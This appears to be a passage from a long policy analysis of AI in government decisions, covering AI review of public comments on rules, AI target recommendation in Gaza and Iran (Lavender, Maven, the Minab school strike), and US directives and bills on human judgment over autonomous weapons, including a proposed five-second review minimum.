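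An agency has to answer serious objections even if only one person raises them, and it can ignore a million letters that contain no argument, so public sentiment is a poor guide to which comments matter. Suppose 100,000 people comment on a rule about train brakes, and ten of them, all engineers, each describe a different serious fault. If the software has a 90 percent chance of passing on each of the ten comments, there is a 65 percent chance that officials will miss at least one. A summary reporting that 99 percent of commenters approve would be accurate but would not help officials find the faults.

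AI review of public comments should be compared with how agencies read them now, which may also miss things. DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the review of 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. If 36 hours is the total staff time, that is 1.3 seconds per comment, about as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a denial. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the estimate was badly wrong and that reviews often took weeks. Software that grouped identical letters and left the unusual ones for people to read would be an improvement. The National Academy of Public Administration makes a similar case for AI that labels the parts of a proposal, so that people can find what concerns them and write more useful comments.

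Courts are the main check on rules made with AI, since they can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is poor. Former officials told Lee that these rules might fail in court because agencies must explain their reasoning and usually can't tell how a model reached its conclusion. Their warning was still a prediction in August 2026. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar concern that agencies will find decisions harder to explain and defend. But a fluent explanation written by Gemini and signed by an official may satisfy a judge even if it had nothing to do with why the agency acted.

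It also matters whether anyone outside the agency can find out that it used AI. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued HUD and the State Department over records about their use of AI, as it explains in *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*. Someone who knew that software had drafted a rule could look for the kinds of mistakes software makes and ask for the instructions it was given.

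### The case against making rules wait

Delay harms people too. If a rail safety rule would prevent ten deaths a month, a 60-day wait would result in about 20 preventable deaths. The process can also favour established companies, which have already paid to comply with the existing rules and can afford lawyers to object to new ones. Each serious objection gives the agency more work. A start-up that would benefit from a change may not know about the proposal, and its potential customers don't comment.

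*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a contradiction in an administration that cuts its workforce while pursuing an ambitious regulatory programme, then turns to AI to do the missing staff's work. An agency that is short of staff for better reasons might still need that help. Suppose the rail rule takes 24 months to draft, two to collect comments, eight to consider them and two more before it takes effect. The comment and waiting periods account for only four of the 36 months. If AI safely cut drafting to one month, the rule would take effect 23 months sooner and save 230 lives without shortening either period, whereas abolishing both periods would save 40.

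These figures are invented and depend on the draft being sound. If a court struck the rule down after a year of litigation, the agency would have to start again and lose much of what it had gained. The same speed would bring a harmful repeal 23 months sooner. People who expect a government to write mostly good rules will therefore want less delay than people who expect it to repeal good ones, and either group may change its mind after an election.

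## Human approval of AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Unlike a wrongly collected debt or a bad regulation, an air strike can't be reversed, so any check on a target has to happen before the strike. The Israeli and American armed forces both use software that recommends targets, and both insist that people make the final decision. Evidence from Gaza and Iran suggests that some of those people had little chance of noticing a mistake.

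### From sensor data to a strike

The main American system is Maven, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven works with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders can ask for one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks the results by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

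People then review the candidates. The military calls the whole process the "kill chain", and it has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the process for targets chosen in advance. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Other staff check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. Planners turn the target database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for individual units (Defense One, 2026).

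| Step | What a person can do | Time, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and matching data | Correct an outdated record | Not published |
| Ranking and recommendation | Remove a target or question its rank | Hours before Maven, minutes with it |
| Legal review | Object to the strike | Not published |
| Final recheck | Flag anything odd | Takes place 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike |
| Approval | Refuse | About 20 seconds in one account from Gaza, not published for Iran |

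Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. The planners save this time when preparing the list of targets, so his statement doesn't show how long anyone spent approving a target.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call described an Israeli system called Lavender. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets.

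According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data that included their social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets (Fortune, 2024). The training data also included some civil defence workers, which could have led the software to treat ordinary emergency work as suspicious. At one point the list of potential targets contained as many as 37,000 people.

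Longreads (2024) reproduces the magazine's description of the human check. One officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time. If one in ten people on the list was not a militant, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Checking that a target was male could remove women from the list, but not male civil defence workers mistaken for fighters. In the earlier model's terms, the reviewer had almost no chance of catching most errors. Each error could also harm relatives. According to The Conversation, the magazine reported that another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people marked by Lavender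 returned home, often to their families.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 officers working ten hours a day. An army could manage that, though it would strike far fewer people in the first weeks. Some in Israeli intelligence saw human approval as an obstacle. The magazine's text, reposted by Progressive Hub, quotes a book whose pseudonymous author hoped technology would resolve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The author turned out to be the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit.

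The Israeli military says the software is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military's position doesn't necessarily contradict the officers, because someone who approves a bombing after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The dispute is about whether that approval was nominal.

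Almost all public knowledge of these checks comes from anonymous testimony, which Fortune said it could not verify. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own practice. Another officer, identified only as B., spoke of "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams. Such testimony is weaker evidence than the company records behind the 1.2-second figure for Cigna's doctors, but six first-hand accounts are better evidence than a general assurance. The military could answer them by publishing how long its reviews took and how often officers refused approval.

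### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as the military could process in a day before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

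Less is known about what the language models did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic. Forecast International judged in *AI in Iran* (2026) that one published depiction of Claude's role appeared inaccurate.

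The evidence about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, is firmer. In a June 2026 court filing, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. None of this evidence shows that either model proposed the target involved in the campaign's worst known error.

### The school in Minab

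On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and nobody has made a final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting. Seven years later, the main database still listed the school as a Guard facility. Staff fed the entry into Maven with other potential targets, and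 Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Semafor, drawing on former military leaders, reports that when human reviewers noticed an anomaly, they sent the target for a closer check by image-recognition software. If both accounts are correct, some staff relied on the software to flag problems, but the closer automated check began only after a person had noticed one.

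The military also had specialists who map where civilians live and work near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

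Just Security also mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is true, missing information was not the only problem. Senator Tim Kaine raised the same possibility in a July letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). He asked why the military had kept the school as a target despite a warning from American intelligence years earlier, and how analysts can formally raise such concerns.

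### What the inquiries have established

On September 17, 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and that the building was their intended target. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to update its records or confirm that the building was a military objective. It called this failure reckless and the strike an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime.

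The mission is an investigative body, and its report doesn't bind anyone. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Gabor Rona argued that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The Pentagon began its own full investigation in March but has published no findings, so the public knows about them mainly from anonymous officials.

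| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American forces hit the school | UN mission, and a preliminary American review according to press reports | Published UN finding; the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The school building was the intended target | UN mission | Published finding, which the United States rejects |
| The targeting record was out of date | UN mission, American officials | The main point on which the accounts agree |
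| Maven recommended the site, and staff relied on it too much | Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon investigation | Press reports of unpublished findings |
| People kept the final authority over targets | Admiral Cooper | Official statement about the campaign |
| There is no evidence that Maven was at fault | Palantir | Company statement |

Palantir adds that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. That may be contractually correct, but it doesn't help an officer who believes the software checks the data. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since no published evidence suggests that the software ordered the strike, but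 his statement doesn't establish what the person who made the decision knew about the building.

In October Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Such a delay damages accountability more directly than a hasty approval does, because voters can't judge officials on findings they haven't seen. The House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin while it does.

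### Testimony about the approval button

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, discussed military AI in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems at once could spot an error quickly enough to stop it.

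Mysyshyn wanted the military to test whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Catching a planted error in such a test would be evidence that an officer has some control, which a record of approvals does not provide. She also wanted people to be able to trace a decision back through the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that this can be difficult with complex statistical software.

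Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed a smaller reform. She wanted the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties to state whether AI had contributed to an incident. The military would then at least have to look for the answer. Its capacity to do so has declined. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had lost staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a system for managing the data.

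The witnesses were researchers and advocates, and none is reported to have taken part in the Iran strikes. Their testimony gives good reasons to distrust approval records, but it can't show how any particular officer made a decision.

### The case for faster analysis

A commander who chooses targets faster than the enemy can react may destroy missiles before launch, which can save civilians as well as soldiers. Software may also be better than people at the tedious work of comparing photographs. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. In Minab, the changes included new walls and a football pitch, which had been visible for years.

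Since the strike, Palantir has built a tool into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, but nobody has published how many it found or missed. Early tests of Maven give reason for caution because it correctly identified tanks only 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those results are old, and the software has presumably improved.

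The Pentagon claims that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified this and that faster validation isn't necessarily more accurate. Even if the tools are as accurate as the slower process, commanders still have to decide how to use the time saved.

Suppose a headquarters has 240 staff hours a day to check targets, and manually checking for civilians near one target takes an hour. The table shows how much time is left for all other checks, such as confirming that a building is still a barracks.

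| Targets a day | Civilian check | Time left per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One hour, by hand | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 1.8 minutes, with AI | 142 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.8 minutes, with AI | 13 minutes |

The software gives reviewers almost an hour more per target if the number of targets stays the same, but far less time than before if the commander uses it to strike ten times as many. The staff numbers here are invented, but the tenfold increase was reported for Maven. Still, the headquarters could not check 1,000 targets a day for civilians by hand.

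Casualty figures don't show whether AI has made bombing safer. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, or about 42 a day. Shoker and Dorsey cite a reported average of 300 a day for the opening campaign against Iraq in 2003. The difference may not be due to AI, because the Iraq war included a ground invasion and the two counts may have used different methods. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need the Pentagon's records of which strikes used it and what they hit.

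### What the approving officer needed besides time

The commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, who in 2004 came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison can't have had long to decide, but he could see the men for himself and had the authority to stop his soldiers.

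An officer who spent another hour reading the Minab entry in the main database would have found the same wrong description. To notice the mistake, someone had to consult a source that didn't depend on that entry, such as a recent satellite photograph, the school's website or the analyst's note from 2019. A second AI system would help only if it used such a source. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war already require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology can raise this standard, because it makes more precautions feasible.

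The officer also needs to be able to refuse a target, and others need to be able to make the officer consider their objections. In Gaza the army reportedly gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, so an officer who investigated a name would have been doing more than the army required. In Central Command, the remaining civilian-harm specialist had no guaranteed part in the process. One remedy would be a hold like the one Australia's royal commission recommended for disputed debts. Once an analyst questioned a target, nobody could strike it until a named officer had answered the objection in writing. Commanders would need an exception for an imminent attack, and might be tempted to overuse it.

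Approving officers usually do not control how many cases they must review. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets for 30 minutes would have taken 500 hours, or about two days for 25 people working ten hours a day. Two days could matter a great deal just before a surprise attack, though the delay otherwise seems modest.

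Many targets, however, can be reviewed well before an attack. There is good reason to decide quickly about a missile launcher, which can drive away within minutes, but a building stays where it is. The Minab record had been wrong for most of a decade, and Central Command could have checked it against a current photograph months before the war without delaying any strikes.

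## American rules for autonomous weapons and the proposed five-second minimum

In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets and officers formally approved the strikes. Other weapons can fire without approval, and the American armed forces have used some of them for decades, including Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, and Patriot, an air-defence missile system. American rules call for human judgment over such weapons, but neither the current rules nor the bills that Congress considered in 2026 are known to set a minimum time for that judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, has proposed a minimum of five seconds.

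### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

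That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It doesn't always require a human in the loop. The policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that an operator who has only scanned a recommendation could satisfy the directive, as could a system that acts without human approval.

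Some vagueness is reasonable because the appropriate level of judgment varies with the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planner may have weeks to consider an attack on a bridge. But the directive offers little help to an officer deciding whether twenty seconds is enough for a particular strike, or to Congress in criticising the decision afterwards.

The directive is more specific about what happens before a weapon enters service. It sets requirements for testing, interfaces and operator control, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These reviews delay a weapon's introduction, much as Green would delay a welfare agency's use of an algorithm, but the public has no part in them. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

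### Moving at "wartime speed"

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". Americans for Responsible Innovation sees this as part of a push across two administrations, which have treated slow adoption as worse than adopting AI before settling questions of safety and oversight.

An army can adopt software quickly without firing quickly. It could buy a targeting system in a month and still give its operators ten minutes for each decision. But fast adoption leaves less time to discover where the software fails, which an operator may be unable to do during an attack.

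Maven's image-recognition software, for example, was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon tried to use it to track refugee movements, but it was of little use until staff added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. Testing the software on Ukrainian landscapes beforehand would have revealed the problem, which a few more seconds per image would not have solved.

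The group also argues that Congress has limited time to act. Once the Pentagon has bought a weapon, companies and politicians have reasons to defend it, and commanders come to rely on it. Building human control into a new weapon also costs less than adding it to hundreds of existing ones.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

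The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It denied planning either of the uses that Anthropic feared, but objected to letting a private company restrict military operations. After talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

The Pentagon has a strong argument about democratic legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. However, its position leaves the limits to existing law, which doesn't specify how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs. Anthropic's restrictions could apply only to its own products, and another supplier might accept the Pentagon's terms. Congress could set limits for every supplier, and several of its members have tried to do so.

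### A second source for five years

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill from July, would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI. Any decision to kill with one of these systems would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision, might count as oversight.

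For the first five years after enactment, the bill's most useful clause would require a commander or operator to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This is closer to what the officers reviewing the school in Minab needed than a minimum pause of any length. But the second source doesn't have to be independent of the first. AI did not produce the outdated database entry for the school, so an officer who checked the software's recommendation against that entry might have complied with the bill and still missed the mistake.

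The five-year limit is also odd, because the clause would expire whether or not AI had become reliable enough by then. Congress could instead keep the requirement until the Pentagon had shown in tests that the pause no longer caught errors.

Beyer's bill would exempt missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. Within a year of enactment, the Pentagon would have to report how far the new rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. This would give Congress better information about the drawbacks of a pause than most of the schemes described earlier. It could also be misleading, because a prevented strike might have hit a legitimate target or a school. The report would be more informative if the Pentagon also had to state how many targets turned out to be wrong.

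### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is longer and stricter. It covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. A designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force and would be accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed.

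The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. The public could hold that officer responsible for every target, but the officer would not necessarily check them. In a campaign like the one in Iran, a very senior officer could hardly study each target.

The bill would also require:

- limits on the time, area and targets of each attack, and an end to the attack if the weapon can't keep within them
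- records of the data and logic behind each target, and of what the operators did
- clear ways for trained operators to stop the weapon
- confidential channels for staff to report concerns about AI, which might help an analyst whose warning about a target had gone unanswered

The HALO Act comes closest to regulating the length of human review, but only in a clause about testing. Tests "may include" checking whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject a recommendation. The Pentagon could skip this check as the bill is written, but if "may" became "must", it would have to find out how long people need with each system. The bill does set a fixed wait for changes to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Pentagon would have to publish 30 days before they took effect.

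Two exemptions could cause trouble. One covers systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. Maven does more than this because it also ranks targets, but a supplier could argue that a simpler program that only lists them is exempt. The other covers urgent defence when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot and nobody is likely to die or be seriously injured. It applies to systems that only stop incoming munitions and, without further explanation, to "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff may have meant defences against enemy drones, but the wording seems to exempt drones themselves.

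### The two defence authorization bills

Most bills on military AI never reach a vote. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, almost always passes, so members of Congress try to add their proposals to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10, 2026. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted their wording.

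The Senate text would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with its review process. According to the Arms Control Association, the text partly explains the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the system selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

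The proposed law would mostly provide for a human on the loop, who could stop a weapon, but its listed features don't include time to decide whether to use the weapon. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to verify that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House bill's reported AI provisions are more administrative. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, they include a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for getting new models into use faster. This fits the general contrast Field (2026) draws in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* between a House that favours industry and innovation and a Senate that is sometimes more rigid.

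| Text | Status | Main requirement | Minimum time for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | None |
| Beyer's bill | Introduced | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop, and a second source for five years | None |
| Schiff's HALO Act | Introduced | A designated commander with ultimate control | None, though tests may examine whether operators have enough |
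| Senate defence bill | Approved in committee | Human judgment, supervision and a way to intervene | None reported |
| House defence bill | Passed by the House | Tracking of AI incidents and faster deployment | None reported |

### Where the legislation stood in December 2026

Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version of the bill on July 14, and the House narrowly passed its version on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, cited President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

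On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a bill that could combine government funding with the defence act. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that some Democrats still wanted the bill to cut off money for the war in Iran unless Congress authorised it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on December 4 that leaders might release the final package within days. Until then, nobody outside the negotiations could be sure that the package still contained the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

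If Congress doesn't finish work on the bills by January 3, 2027, they expire and the new Congress has to start over. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so he would probably bring his proposals back.

Also on December 3, the Pentagon published a timetable for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by the following October, without waiting for the outcome, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The article also reported that support for the command in the defence bill looked uncertain. The lack of a full-year budget did delay some new weapons that autumn, because programmes due to begin in the 2027 financial year generally couldn't start under the temporary funding law. Congress had therefore paused new programmes for several months, but for reasons unrelated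 to the risks of autonomy.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty specifically governing autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement that most countries want. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group leading the talks was to report to a review conference that November.

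The group's draft text in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American directive, it lets the length of any review depend on the circumstances. Even if the countries agree to negotiate a treaty, it will bind only those that join. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a minimum decision window, because a country could remove the delay with a software update.

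### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group accepts that autonomy has military value and doesn't propose to ban it. It argues that a person supervising a fast machine can end up approving whatever it does, and that training can't help an operator who has no time to think.

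The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Systems that intercept incoming munitions would be exempt. The group's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying an approaching rocket within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds.

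The group says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm and force the military to justify anything more autonomous. That would be true only if the weapon had to wait for an operator's approval as well as for five seconds. If it fired automatically when the time ran out, an operator looking at another screen would approve an attack by doing nothing. Congress would need to state the approval requirement explicitly in any law.

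The proposed minimum would also need to specify whether the five seconds apply to each drone's wait or to the operator's time on each target. Suppose one operator supervises twelve drones, and all of them recommend a target at the same moment. If the countdowns run simultaneously, the operator has an average of about 0.4 seconds for each target, even though every drone waits five seconds. If they run one after another, the operator has the intended five seconds for each target, but the last drone waits a minute.

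For planned attacks, the minimum would change very little. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target took about four times as long as it would require. Five seconds for each of the first 1,000 American targets in Iran comes to 83 minutes of one person's time. The minimum would therefore take little time to meet, but a military could comply with it fully while its officers approved lists they had barely read.

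### Where the number comes from

The group bases its minimum on research into "situation awareness", which has three stages. A person first notices what is there, then understands what it means, and then predicts what will happen next. A radar operator who hasn't yet identified an aircraft can't predict what it will do.

The lower limit comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. The group concludes from these studies that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation, keep improving until about seven seconds, and benefit less from extra time after that.

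The driving study it cites, by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), doesn't support a five-second minimum very well. 34 people watched animated clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they marked where the other cars had been and estimated their relative speeds. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving between 7 and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Somebody deciding whether an aircraft is attacking needs to know its speed and direction, which suggests that five seconds is too short for the third stage.

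These participants also had no prior knowledge of each scene. An officer who has watched a radar screen for an hour already knows much of what is on it and may need less time to assess a new object. But a mistake about whether an aircraft is hostile is harder to notice than a car in the next lane. The study therefore can't really establish how many seconds the minimum for a weapon should be.

The upper limit comes from a Canadian military study by Bryant and Smith (2011) of technology that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, soldiers identified others less well when position information arrived about ten seconds late. The group treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting becomes harmful. But delaying a decision is different from delaying information, because the operator's information improves during the pause if the display keeps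 updating.

The five-second minimum also conflicts with the group's own argument. In its longer paper, the group claims that when an attack unfolds in ten seconds or less, an operator can't understand a recommendation and override it in time. If that is right, a five-second window is no use either. The group partly concedes this by calling five seconds a floor that makes other improvements possible. It wants longer windows where there are many civilians, the target is ambiguous or the action is hard to reverse. It also wants suppliers to document, before they win a contract, what data a system learned from and where it fails.

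A fixed minimum is easier to audit than "appropriate" judgment or "enough time", because an auditor can check the length of the pause in a log. But the military may then measure only the seconds, because they are easy to measure, and not whether anyone used them.

### The Tornado and the second Patriot mistake

Americans for Responsible Innovation takes its main example from the invasion of Iraq. On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system mistook the jet for an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The group says the operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the target and the missile's impact, but admits that the case doesn't prove a five-second window would have saved the Tornado.

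The British inquiry gave a different time for the decision to fire, about a minute. It also found that the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This is the best evidence for a delay in the episode, and it has little to do with human reflection. The information that would have corrected the mistake hadn't arrived yet, as in Susser's example of the apparent death threat. A pause might have prevented the shot even if the operator had learned nothing during it, provided the system stopped the attack once its own assessment changed. Whether five seconds would have been long enough is unknown.

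The proposed rule might not have applied, because Patriot had classified its target as an incoming missile and the proposal exempts systems that intercept missiles. Beyer's bill also exempts missile defence. When an exemption depends on how the software classifies the target, mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile also removes the rule's protection. Congress could limit the exemption to weapons that are physically unable to bring down an aircraft with people in it, or to places where friendly aircraft don't fly, but neither limit would suit a battery that has to defend against both missiles and jets.

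After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that somebody would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. This safeguard failed on April 2, when a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. The officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire. The system was already treating the aircraft as a target, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

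In this case, five seconds might well have helped. The officer only needed to see that the system was about to fire when he hadn't meant it to, not to work out whether the aircraft was friendly. A screen showing a five-second countdown to launch and a way to cancel could have alerted him. People can often correct a slip like this much faster than they can correct a mistaken belief. But the system had misidentified the Navy jet, too, as a missile, so the same exemption could have removed the countdown.

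### A crew with minutes to decide

Having much longer than five seconds to decide did not prevent the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had somewhat less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than forty times the proposed minimum.

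The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The crew's radio warnings went unanswered, which seemed to confirm the threat. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to make the information fit their expectations.

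Unlike the Patriot crew, who had trusted a machine that was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. A rule that makes a machine wait for a human does nothing to prevent that error. An automatic warning that the reported descent didn't match the recorded altitude might have helped the crew more than another minute to decide.

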